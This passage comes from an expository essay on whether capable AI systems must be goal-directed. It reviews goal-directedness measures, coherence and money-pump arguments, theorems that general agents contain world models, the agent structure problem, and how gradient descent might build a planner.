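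MEG(π, *U*) = max_*q* E_π [ Σ ( log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

- The sum Σ runs over all the decisions the system makes. In each one, *d* is the option it picks, *s* is the information it has, and *n* is the number of options.
- *q* is a model of how a system that cares about *U* would behave, and *q*(*d* | *s*) is the probability this model gives to the option the system picked. For each level of expected utility that a system could reach, there is a *q* that reaches it while being as random as possible otherwise.
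- log(1/*n*) is the score of pure guesswork, which gives every option the same probability.
- E_π is the average over situations and choices when the system follows its actual policy π.
- max_*q* selects the model that predicts best.

Entropy measures randomness. Choosing the most random model at each level of success avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it serves *U*. It also allows for incompetence, so a clumsy robot can still count as pursuing a goal.

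Suppose a parcel lies behind the left or the right door with equal chance, and a lamp shows the robot which one. The robot picks the correct door 90% of the time, whichever side it is on. The utility function gives 1 for finding the parcel and 0 otherwise. Each *q* is then a model that picks the correct door with some fixed probability, and the model with a probability of 0.9 predicts best. Using logarithms to base 2, its average score is

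0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.47

Random guessing scores log₂(1/2) = −1, so MEG is −0.47 − (−1), or about 0.53 bits. This equals 1 minus the entropy of a choice that is correct 90% of the time. A model that picked the correct door 80% of the time would give only 0.48 bits, and a model that never made mistakes would fail completely because it gives zero probability to choices the robot sometimes makes. A robot that always chooses correctly scores 1 bit, and one that chooses at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues give a similar example of a mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. They use natural logarithms and get 0.19, which is about 0.28 bits.

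A robot that always goes left also scores 0. It is perfectly predictable, but knowing where the parcel is doesn't help to predict it. A robot that always picks the wrong door scores a full bit, because avoiding the parcel every time is as unlikely to be an accident as finding it every time. MacDermott and colleagues note that scores for such avoidance could be made negative.

MEG adds up evidence over decisions, so ten trips by the 90% robot give 5.3 bits. A high total may therefore reflect the length of the task more than how consistently the system pursues its goal.

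If the observer doesn't know the goal, the measure takes the highest score across a class of utility functions, which brings back the invented-goal problem. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by restricting what a goal can be about, for example to the state of the world and not the system's own actions. Without such a restriction, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would be uninformative.

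They also prove that a system will score at least as high for a means as for an end it can affect only through that means. For example, if a robot's choices affect whether a customer gets a parcel only by affecting whether the parcel reaches the mail room, the robot will score at least as high for getting it to the mail room as for getting it to the customer. This helps people look for signs of long-term goals, which should show up in the system's effects on the near future. But you can't tell from the score which of the two outcomes the robot is pursuing.

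### Changing the effects of actions

Kenton and colleagues use experiments to separate means from ends. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. They argue that Orseau and colleagues' comparison fails when a system makes a single choice between two options, because the behaviour is too short to compress. The comparison also uses only the system's actual behaviour, so it may classify a system as goal-directed when its behaviour suits a goal by chance, as with the rock that blocks a pipe.

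In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and ice makes the mouse slip in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. An experimenter changes these probabilities and lets the mouse learn about each change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse starts to go left. If the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way most of the time, it should step left to end up on the right. The mouse passes the test because it changes its behavior when the consequences of its actions change.

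The experimenter then makes the reward independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. By repeating such tests for every variable, the experimenter can work out which are decisions and which are the ends they serve. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the right answer, assuming that agents respond optimally to every change and that experimenters can make all the changes needed and tell the agents about them. Making and communicating these changes is feasible in a small simulation, but much harder with a company or a brain.

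MacDermott, who worked on both papers, and his later co-authors criticise the procedure for depending on labels. The experimenter has to mark some variables as "mechanisms", such as the rule for where the cheese appears, without a definition of what qualifies. If someone describes the same mouse without these labels, the procedure finds no agent. MacDermott and his co-authors prefer a score to a yes-or-no verdict, but admit that their score, MEG, describes behaviour only in the conditions where someone measured it. They suggest computing MEG from experiments like Kenton and colleagues' as a possible remedy.

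### Scores for actual policies

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a small grid in which a simulated agent must reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. As the share of random moves in the agent's policy rose from 10% to 90%, its MEG score for the environment's actual reward fell from 2.4 to almost zero. When they used a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score at 10% was 26.1. Even in a toy world with a known reward, the learned utility function predicted the policy far better than the reward did. This is probably because the agent's random moves were as likely near the cliff as elsewhere, while a model of a competent agent assigns low probability to mistakes that lose a lot of reward.

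Another experiment enlarged the goal from one square to four. Measured against the actual reward, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence of trying. The score stayed between 32 and 36 when measured against a utility function found by search, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those.

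In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) look for a measure of goal-directedness that scales to larger systems. They generate policies in three ways: by choosing one at random, by choosing a random reward function and finding a policy that does well on it, and by doing the same with a sparse reward function, one that gives rewards in only a few places. Sparse rewards should favour policies that look further ahead. They then train a classifier to tell two of these groups apart. If the classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of belonging to the more goal-directed group, the policy's score is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

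A classifier learned to separate solutions from random policies in artificial environments with ten states and four actions. Its most useful clue was whether a policy ever chose to stay where it was, followed by how many other states the policy could reach. Policies with high scores tended to keep moving and to keep many states within reach, which other researchers have linked to power-seeking. However, the classifier may mostly have detected competence, since solutions are more competent than random policies.

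Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies received a training signal for every token and others for only one random token per sequence. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity could tell the two kinds apart, even when they had learned from a different mathematics dataset, and it placed models trained on ten tokens per sequence in between. Xu and Rivera call these results preliminary. The classifier does detect how sparse the training signal was, but predicting one random token doesn't obviously take more foresight than predicting all of them, so inferring goals from sparseness needs separate support.

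### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Much of the case against these measures concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse heading for cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese or only to keep it from other mice. Researchers who use these measures can answer that experiments separate many such goals. If the mouse ignores a different food, it was not just trying to stop being hungry. No finite series of experiments rules out every alternative, but that is true of most empirical hypotheses.

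Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a grid without cheese, where wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. They say that all behaviour there counts as equally goal-directed toward cheese. That is correct, but MEG gives every policy a score of zero, which is sensible when nothing the mouse does could affect the outcome. Their example of two mice competing for the same cheese is a bigger problem for MEG. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits where MEG can be used, though a measure that is hard to compute can still be objective.

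Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that such networks don't encode goals directly. But running a network on examples from both tasks would probably show which one it had learned. The weights therefore do contain that information, and the experiment mainly shows that these classifiers couldn't extract it. A neuroscience finding they cite supports their point better. In mice that had learned a task, researchers found brain activity that tracked progress through it, so a mouse may not need to represent its goal explicitly to reach it.

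The researchers who proposed the measures had already conceded much of Rajcic and Søgaard's criticism. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, and MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) develops a theory of "as-if" agency, which applies to thermostats whether or not they are truly agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) says that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and questions whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle.

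The scores are therefore relative to a frame, in Abel and colleagues' sense, but they aren't arbitrary. Two observers who agree on the variables and the candidate goals will get the same score for the robot at the two doors. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers use them only in suitable settings and state their assumptions.

### What behaviour leaves open

A practical reason to attribute goals to an AI is to predict what it will do in untested conditions. Bellot and colleagues show that such predictions can fail even when the observer knows the goal. They assume that an AI always picks the decision it believes is best, that observers know what it is trying to maximise, and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the training environment.

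Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. In training, A succeeds with 40% of patients and B with 60%. The AI is then used on patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit everything observable in training equally well but give different predictions for these patients. In the first, A would succeed 20% of the time and B 80%, while in the second, A would succeed 80% of the time and B 40%. An AI with the first model will choose B and an AI with the second will choose A, though their past behaviour gives no way to tell them apart.

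They also prove exactly when observers can rule a decision out. Let *z* be the new condition, here the fixed blood pressure, and let utilities run from 0 to 1. If the AI has no further information about the case, observers can be sure that it won't choose *b* when some alternative *a* satisfies

*P*_a(*z*) *E*_a[*Y* | *z*] > *P*_b(*z*) *E*_b[*Y* | *z*] + 1 − *P*_b(*z*)

*P*_a(*z*) is how often the condition occurred in training when the AI chose *a*, and *E*_a[*Y* | *z*] is the average utility in those cases. The left side is the lowest value the AI could assign to *a*, since it counts every case in which the condition didn't occur as a total failure. The right side is the highest value the AI could assign to *b*, since it counts all such cases as total successes. In the medical example, the condition occurred in only 40% of cases. The lowest possible value for B is 0.4 and the highest for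 A is 0.8, so observers can't rule out A, and they can't rule out B either.

If the condition had occurred in 95% of cases, with B succeeding in 90% of them and A in 50%, B's lowest value would be about 0.86 and A's highest about 0.53. Observers could then be certain that the AI would choose B. Behaviour is therefore a good guide to what an AI will do only under conditions that were common in training. Bellot and colleagues take their results as support for designing or inferring AI systems' world models, which behaviour alone often leaves undetermined. In practice, observers also seldom know the AI's goal for certain, so even more futures are consistent with what they have seen.

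## Do theorems show that capable systems must be goal-directed?

A system's observed behaviour usually fits more than one account of its goals and beliefs. We might learn more from a theorem proving that any system above a certain level of competence must have a certain internal structure. People who expect capable AI to be goal-directed have appealed to theorems about consistent preferences and about world models. Some of them also hope for a theorem that would let us infer a system's structure from its behaviour.

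### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers a chair to a lamp, a clock to the chair, and the lamp to the clock, and will pay a dollar for any trade it likes. It starts with the lamp. A trader offers the chair for the lamp and a dollar, then the clock for the chair and a dollar, then the lamp for the clock and a dollar. The agent accepts all three trades and ends up with the lamp again, three dollars poorer. A hundred rounds would cost it $300. Philosophers call this a money pump.

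An agent that plans ahead can escape this simple version. Suppose it knows that the trader will make at most these three offers and will leave if it refuses one. It can work out that if it takes the clock, it will end up with the lamp again, so it stops at the chair, having paid one dollar for something it preferred. More elaborate pumps catch some agents with foresight too. But every pump works only on an agent that has preferences, acts on them and minds losing money, so a system such as a calculator can't be pumped.

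John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, from the 1940s, describes agents whose preferences are in good order. It concerns choices between lotteries, such as a 30% chance of the chair and a 70% chance of the clock, and has four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z. The agent with the lamp violates this.
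- Continuity: if it ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to it as Y.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one it prefers.

An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it had a utility function and always picked the lottery with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Its choices also determine those utilities, apart from the scale. If the agent is indifferent between Y and a lottery with a 70% chance of X and a 30% chance of Z, and we set the utility of X at 1 and Z at 0, then the utility of Y must be 0.7.

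This result is about the pattern of an agent's choices. It doesn't imply that the agent stores any such numbers or compares outcomes, and it doesn't limit what the agent wants. People often infer much more from it, reasoning that a capable AI will be hard to exploit, that anything hard to exploit maximises expected utility, and that a capable AI will therefore pursue some goal in the world.

### Does every behaviour fit a utility function?

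In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that maximising expected utility doesn't imply pursuing a goal. He points out that if a utility function can apply to whole histories of the universe, it can simply reward whatever the system does, like the invented goals that fit any robot's past moves. Even the agent with the lamp can then count as consistent. If it values a history in which it goes round the circle paying a dollar at each step, it got what it wanted by spending the three dollars.

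One reply is to restrict what utility can depend on. Suppose it can depend only on the room where a robot ends up and the charge left in its battery, with more charge being better. No utility function of this kind makes it best for the robot to drive from the lobby to the kitchen, return to the lobby and stop, because the trip wastes charge. Coherence then rules out some behaviour, so we could learn something about a system from finding that it is coherent. But whoever imposes the restriction has to assume that the robot cares about where it ends up and not about how it moves, because the theorem doesn't show this.

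Another reply is that arbitrary behaviour is physically impossible, since a table listing a patternless response to every history would be larger than the universe. That is true, and it is related to the complexity penalties in some measures of goal-directedness. But it rules out only behaviour without any pattern, so it does not rule out the robot that always turns left.

Katja Grace's post *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives a more modest defence in its title. An agent that notices its inconsistent preferences are making it worse off, by its own standards, has a reason to fix them. Training could have a similar effect from outside if it rewards results and inconsistency wastes resources. This seems right, but the first pressure works only on a system that already has preferences, and the second works only where the training task penalizes waste.

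### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the earlier step, from being hard to exploit to maximising expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he says that no theorem establishes the common claim that an agent risks pursuing dominated strategies unless we can represent it as an expected utility maximiser. A strategy is dominated if another available one is sure to be at least as good and sometimes better. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, the four conditions are premises, and the proof does not show that an agent that breaks one will be worse off.

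Money-pump arguments are supposed to fill the gap, but Thornley thinks they fail to establish completeness. An agent might have no preference between a piano and a holiday, and still have none when $100 is added to the holiday, even though it prefers the holiday with $100 to the holiday alone. This lack of preference isn't indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer the holiday once the $100 was added.

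A trader can try to exploit this. The agent starts with the holiday and $100. It has no objection to swapping them for the piano, and then swapping the piano for the holiday alone. If it does both, it loses $100 for nothing. But it can avoid the loss by remembering what it has given up and never choosing anything it likes less than an option it turned down earlier. Under this rule, it keeps the piano after the first swap. This protects it from this money pump, although its preferences are still incomplete and no utility function represents them.

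Critics of *There are no coherence theorems* point out that people also use "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result showing that agents that avoid some kind of self-defeat have some tidy property. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem counts in this sense. A more substantial objection, from a commenter on the post, is that the case against coherence arguments needs a stronger attack on completeness itself and on other ways of building money pumps.

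A better reply is that incomplete preferences can leave an agent worse off even without a trader. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have the holiday and be offered the piano with $100, or to have the piano and be offered the holiday with $100. If it always keeps what it has, it has a 50% chance of ending up with each. If it always swaps, it has the same chances and also gets $100. It should therefore commit to swapping before it knows which offer is coming, and it will then act as if $100 were enough to decide between the two. This is some reason to expect incomplete preferences to become complete over time. But the argument applies only to agents that foresee such choices and can bind themselves in advance, and an agent that keeps its piano never picks something it likes less than what was on offer.

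The gap matters in practice because, if stable agents with incomplete preferences are possible, developers might build one that has no preference between continuing to run and shutting down, and that wouldn't accept even a small loss to keep running. The coherence arguments do support the claim that a system with preferences about the world will probably pursue them more consistently as it improves. But they don't show that a system with general ability will have a lasting goal in the first place, which is the step missing from the simple-core argument.

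### What competence reveals about the world

A second group of results assumes that an agent is competent but assumes nothing about its preferences. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see its current state and get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of its actions' effects do not change over time.

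A goal in this setting is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice, such as repairing a machine or alerting an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action.

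The competence condition allows for mistakes. For every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is a failure rate between 0 and 1. Let *P* be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query the agent's choices can calculate an estimate *P̂* with

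|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a stiff door opens on 80% of pushes and the parcel robot has a failure rate of 10% on goals up to depth 201, the error is at most about 0.04. The same bound holds for a robot with a failure rate of 90% on goals up to depth 1,801. So even an unreliable agent must have learned a lot about its environment if it has some success with very long tasks.

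The proof uses goals that make the agent's choices reveal what it expects. The experimenter tells the robot to turn left or right and then push the door ten times. If it turns left, it succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times, and if it turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than *r* times. When *r* is 7, turning left has a 32% chance of success and turning right has a 68% chance. When *r* is 8, the chances are 62% and 38%, so a good robot switches from right to left. An observer who knew nothing about the door could infer from the switch that it usually opens about eight times in ten.

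A robot with a failure rate of 10% has to make the same choices, because the wrong turn would cut its chance of success by about 40% or more at either threshold. With more pushes, the observer can locate the switch more precisely, so the error shrinks as *n* grows. Repeating the procedure for every state and action gives a complete world model.

This is compatible with Bellot and colleagues' proof that an AI's past behaviour can leave its beliefs largely undetermined, because the two results concern different settings. In Bellot and colleagues' setting, observers watch an AI serve one goal and then have to predict its choices under conditions that were rare in training. Richens and colleagues query the agent about many goals in one unchanging environment.

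### What "contain" means here

The theorem has three easily overlooked limits. First, it applies only to agents that can handle goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the next step need not have a world model. To get through a door now, for example, a robot needs to know which door is most likely to open, but not how likely that is.

Second, "contain" refers to information, not machinery. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would also meet the condition. The observer's algorithm would extract the door's probability from the table's entries, even though looking up an action involves no calculation of that probability.

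The last limit, and the most important for the structure claim, is that the experimenter supplies the goal along with the history. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and methods for inferring goals derive a goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues derive a world model from a policy and a goal, so they can't also derive the goal. Like the satellite navigation device, their agent may have no goal of its own.

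The direction of the proof also matters for Ngo's dispute with Yudkowsky. Ngo asked whether a system could understand the world without being good at acting on it. Richens and colleagues show that a system can't be good at acting across many goals without having learned how the world works. Their result doesn't bear on Ngo's suggestion, but it supports a link that Yudkowsky made. He grouped knowing what the environment is like with knowing which outputs have which effects, and a system with general skill at the second must have the first.

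### Forerunners and extensions

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which they summarized as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem proves much less than this. Under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its surroundings as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby called that fixed set of responses a model. But the response could be the same in every state, so a heater that is always on would count as a model of a room that always needs heat.

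In a closer forerunner from 2024, Richens and Everitt showed that an agent that copes well with a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Coping with such changes requires more knowledge than coping with new goals. If two features of a state always change together, for example, an agent can plan perfectly well without knowing which one causes the other, until somebody interferes with one of them.

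The 2025 theorem has strict conditions, but Richens and colleagues found that their method still works when an agent doesn't meet them. They trained an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every amount of training they tried, the agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the method's accuracy. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

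Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. For these agents the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent allowed to fail half the time could toss a coin at the first step and reveal nothing. He also extended it to agents that can't fully see their environment, which oddly implies that an agent to which every state looks the same would still have to know the transition probabilities.

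Cifuentes's explanation of this makes the theorem seem less about skilled agents. In his proof, the best policy moves at random after the first step. The robot has unlimited time, so it will keep coming back to the stiff door however it wanders, and it only has to decide whether to turn left or right at the start. The goals also refer to the real state of the world, so the robot can succeed without ever knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. And if goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looked the same would not need to know anything.

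Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the demand for competence at every goal with a limit on average losses. He turns prediction into bets on whether some event will follow a series of actions. Let *m* be how far the likelier outcome's probability is above one half, and *w* the chance that the agent bets on the other one. Its regret, the share of the best possible success rate that it gives up, is

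regret = *w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*)

If the likelier outcome has a probability of 80%, regret is 0.75 times the rate of wrong bets, so an agent with a regret of 3% bets wrongly 4% of the time. If the probability is only 51%, the same regret allows it to bet wrongly more than three quarters of the time. Low regret therefore forces an agent to keep track only of differences that matter a lot to its bets. Nayebi says explicitly that the tasks one tests determine the structure one can prove.

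His theorem about memory has some bearing on the representation claim. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets, a successful agent's memory must differ between them. Suppose the robot sees a clerk pick up either an empty cup or a letter, and then sees her in a corridor with her back turned. To bet well on whether she will turn toward the kitchen or the mail room, it must remember something that tracks where she is trying to go. But remembering only "cup" would be enough, so the theorem doesn't show that the robot has a general concept of a goal. Nayebi also proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same bets, and neither remembers any distinction that the bets don't require, their memories differ only in how they label things. This resembles Wentworth and Lorell's result about natural latents, but it starts from success at tasks rather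 than agreement about probabilities.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that must work out for itself which of several environments it is in. For example, two buildings might have identical lobbies, with the kitchen to the left in one and to the right in the other. A robot that does well in both must remember, when it reaches the lobby, something about how it got there. If it always passes through the lobby, delays hardly matter, and its overall shortfall is a tenth of the loss from a wrong turn, then the distributions of its memory states in the two buildings must differ by at least about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot could tell the buildings apart without having a world model, so to show that it has one, Yamin and colleagues have to assume that its memory also contains enough to predict how well each action would serve a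 further set of test goals.

In all this work, someone other than the system specifies the goals or bets. The theorems support the idea that generally capable systems all have information about how their environment responds to them. That fits the idea of a simple core, if the core is understood as what every such system must accomplish. The theorems don't show that these systems share a mechanism, much less one that includes a goal.

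### From behaviour to structure

Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. An obvious counterexample is a giant lookup table, which could behave exactly like a planner. It extends the parcel robot's table of habits to every possible sequence of observations.

Garrabrant didn't think that such tables settle the matter, because it may take something with an agent-like architecture to work out the entries of a good one. A program that prints every possible table isn't a counterexample either, since somebody still has to find the good table among them. His fuller conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to people's attention.

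The fuller version is more plausible but less useful for predicting what trained networks are like. A network's causal history includes its developers and the people who wrote its training text, all of whom have agent-like architecture. The conjecture could be true of the network only because of them, just as the thermostat passes Kenton and colleagues' test only when its designers are included. To support the structure claim, a theorem has to show that the architecture is in the system itself.

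Altair and colleagues tried to set up such a theorem in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). As a working hypothesis, they take agent structure to have three parts: a world model that improves with observation, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of values that selects among the results. They imagine running every policy in a class across many environments, scoring the results and discarding the policies that score badly. The environments have to be varied, because if they were all simple mazes without loops, a policy that just followed the left-hand wall would pass.

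Lookup tables would survive this filter, so Altair and colleagues add a limit on description length. A table is about the longest way to describe a given behaviour. A policy that must be short and still do well has to compress the table, and they hope that the compressed version will have agent structure. The limit can't be shorter than the shortest true agent, or no good policies would remain. They would like to prove that the minimum amount of agent structure among the survivors rises as policies run for longer, come closer to ideal performance and face a tighter length limit. Another way to exclude tables is to keep adding new environments, because a finite table will eventually lack a row it needs.

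A size limit alone rules out lookup tables, but it doesn't rule out a collection of rules that is shorter than the shortest agent and performs as well. Altair and colleagues' argument requires that no such collection exists once the environments are varied enough, and that is most of what they set out to prove. Description length also ignores running time, an omission that weakened Yudkowsky's comparison of a planner with a rule book.

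Altair and colleagues don't claim to have a theorem, or even a conjecture, because they haven't yet defined what "agent structure" measures. They would be just as interested in a disproof, meaning a policy that does robustly well with no agent structure. Dovetail, the research group where Cifuentes works, calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture" on its page *Agent structure problem*.

The results of 2025 and 2026 make progress on one of the three parts, the world model, though they show only that the information is present. Richens, Cifuentes, Nayebi and Yamin and their colleagues prove nothing comparable about a planning module or a representation of values. The closest result is Nayebi's corollary that when the kind of test changes from time to time, a successful agent's memory must track which kind currently applies. He compares such lasting internal variables to functional components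 of emotion, but these variables track a feature of the tests, and a system could do that without preferring any outcome.

A proof covering all three parts would supply what the simple-core argument lacks, because Altair and colleagues count a representation of values as part of an agent. But the proof would not identify those values. Altair and colleagues point out that a policy can score well on one utility function while trying to increase a different but similar one, so a developer who knew that a system had a goal would still have to find out what it was.

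## Would training build a goal-pursuing system out of simpler parts?

Each step of gradient descent changes a network's weights only slightly, so a planner would have to develop gradually. For training to produce a system with a world model, a planning module and values, each part has to improve performance before the others are complete. *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, by the AI alignment writer Thane Ruthenis, describes how this might happen. Ruthenis calls the account highly speculative and expects its details to be wrong, but it makes clear what sort of environment would reward each stage.

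### From reflexes to planning

Ruthenis gives the example of a network that learns to play platform games, in which a character runs and jumps through levels. The network starts with heuristics, such as jumping when a projectile approaches and moving right when the exit is to the right. These are enough as long as the situations stay similar.

Now suppose the height of the character's jump varies between levels. The network will do better if it makes a test jump at the start of each level and adjusts its timing. Jump height is a single number, so a fixed formula can make the adjustment, and the network still needs no standard of success. Ruthenis thinks GPT-3 could already do something similar when it picked up a task from a few examples.

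Features of the game can combine. In some levels the jump button also fires a shot, and the levels contain enemies, spiked ceilings and vases that the player shouldn't break. Ten features that may be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give over a billion. The network can't memorise the right adjustment for each, so Ruthenis argues that it must experiment and keep what works, which requires an internal measure of success. This measure will be something that correlated with reward in training, though not necessarily the reward itself.

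The structure claim depends heavily on this step. Ruthenis argues generally that a system able to do well in any unfamiliar environment needs a way to judge its own performance. But a system doesn't always need one to handle a large number of combinations. The rule "don't fire if something fragile is in the way" handles vases in every combination, and a few dozen similar rules might cover most of the game. The measure of performance could also be temporary, like the address entered in a satellite navigation device. The argument makes it plausible that very adaptable systems judge their results by some measure, but not that they judge everything by one lasting goal.

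The next step is a world model. Experimenting during play can kill the character, so the network benefits from predicting the likely results beforehand. This assumes that mistakes seriously hurt performance and that what the network knows about jumping and shooting separately helps it predict the result of combining them. A model of a typical level is enough at first, but if objects also combine in too many ways for that model to cover, the network has to fit its model to the level it is in. The theorems on world models support this step by showing that competence at many long tasks requires information about the environment.

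Ruthenis has also tried to state the conditions for this step mathematically. He imagines a system that stores as many good responses as its memory can hold. If most new situations are too different from the ones those responses were for, the system can't copy or blend old responses and has to work out what situation it is in. He hesitated to conclude that the system must then search for the best action, because it might calculate the action directly, as a calculator computes a sum.

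Once the network can model its actual surroundings, it can simulate several sequences of moves and choose one it predicts will succeed. This is worth doing if small differences between moves matter a lot and the predictions stay accurate for several moves ahead. Ruthenis mostly describes this step rather than arguing for it, but a network that already has an accurate model and a measure of success needs little else to take it.

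In the last step, planning overrides the heuristics. The heuristics dominate at first, but training then gives more influence to whichever component does better. The planner leads the character into unfamiliar places where it can find more reward. The heuristics work badly there, so the planner gains influence and leads the character into even less familiar places. Ruthenis points out that human planning likewise created societies and technology unlike anything our instincts evolved for.

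This feedback requires that unfamiliar places offer more reward and that training continues in them. In a game that rewards fast reactions on familiar paths, the planner could lose influence instead. Ruthenis also allows that several small optimisers might arise in one network. He expects that with unlimited training one would come to dominate or they would merge. But real training is limited, and humans still have many instincts that compete with their plans.

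### When is a planner shorter than a table?

The outcome also depends on which design the learning method favors. We can quantify Yudkowsky's rule-book argument that a planner can have a much shorter description than a table.

Suppose a system faces *N* independent choices, each between two options. A table needs one bit per choice, so it costs *N* bits. A planner costs *C* bits for its map and search procedure, plus 2 bits to specify one of four goals. The planner is shorter when

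*N* > *C* + 2

Suppose *C* is 10,000 (an invented figure) and the parcel robot always chooses between two doors. In the ten-room building with no locked doors, the table has 100 rows of one bit each, so it is much shorter than the planner. If any of twenty doors may be locked, the table needs about 105 million bits, and the planner is about ten thousand times shorter.

But a planner with four possible goals can produce at most four of the 2^*N* possible tables. The saving requires training to reward the choices the planner would make under one of those goals. This is likely for deliveries but unlikely for English spelling, where a learner must memorise many exceptions that don't follow from any goal.

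Training could also produce a simple rule with a list of exceptions, rather than a planner or a complete table. Suppose the rule "if the door is locked, try the other one" takes 300 bits and is usually right. Identifying one exception among 105 million cases takes 27 bits, and correcting it takes no more because there are only two doors. The rule is therefore shorter than the planner if it has up to 359 exceptions. If it fails in 1% of all cases, it has about a million exceptions, and the planner is far shorter. But training corrects mistakes only in the cases it includes. If it includes just a few hundred of the exceptions, the rule with its corrections is the shorter way to get a perfect score in training.

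All four planners have the same length, so a preference for short descriptions could favour having a goal without favouring the one the developers intended. Two bits are enough to specify a goal only if the planner can already represent all four outcomes. Otherwise the description must also define the outcome. The representation claim might support the structure claim because a learner that already has a concept of some outcome could adopt it as a goal with little added description length.

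### Why gradient descent might settle for something else

The loss function does not depend on description length, and a network has the same number of weights whether it contains a planner or a lookup table. Training can still favor simple methods indirectly. If a method works without many of the weights being set precisely, more settings of the weights will implement it, and training is more likely to reach one of them. However, a method that is simple in this sense may still require a long program in a programming language.

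A planner uses less memory than a table of stored moves but does more computation. Looking ten moves ahead with two options at each move means considering 1,024 sequences, while a table needs only one look-up. A network with a fixed number of layers can also carry out only a limited number of successive steps before it must answer. A programmer can write "repeat until you find a route" in one line, but a network without loops needs a separate set of weights for each repetition. Language models that write out their reasoning partly escape this limit, because they can read their intermediate steps and continue from them. The argument from short descriptions is therefore stronger for those models than for a network that must answer at once.

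Learning heuristics first may also make a network less likely to learn search. A heuristic helps as soon as the network acquires it, but a partial search procedure may not help at all. If heuristics already handle 95% of the training cases, only the remaining 5% produce much pressure to change, and a partial search procedure may do no better on those.

Ruthenis met this objection when he argued in a later post, *in defense of wrapper minds*, that training pushes systems toward a single goal. One critic replied that even if some setting of the weights would need no further correction, there may be no series of small improvements that leads there. Another argued that natural selection might favour a mutation that made people direct all their planning at passing on their genes, but that such a mutation is probably not within reach of the human genome. Ruthenis's story about the platform game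 partly answers the objection, since every step in it is useful in itself. Whether this answer applies to a particular network depends on how the network was trained.

### Many drives or one goal?

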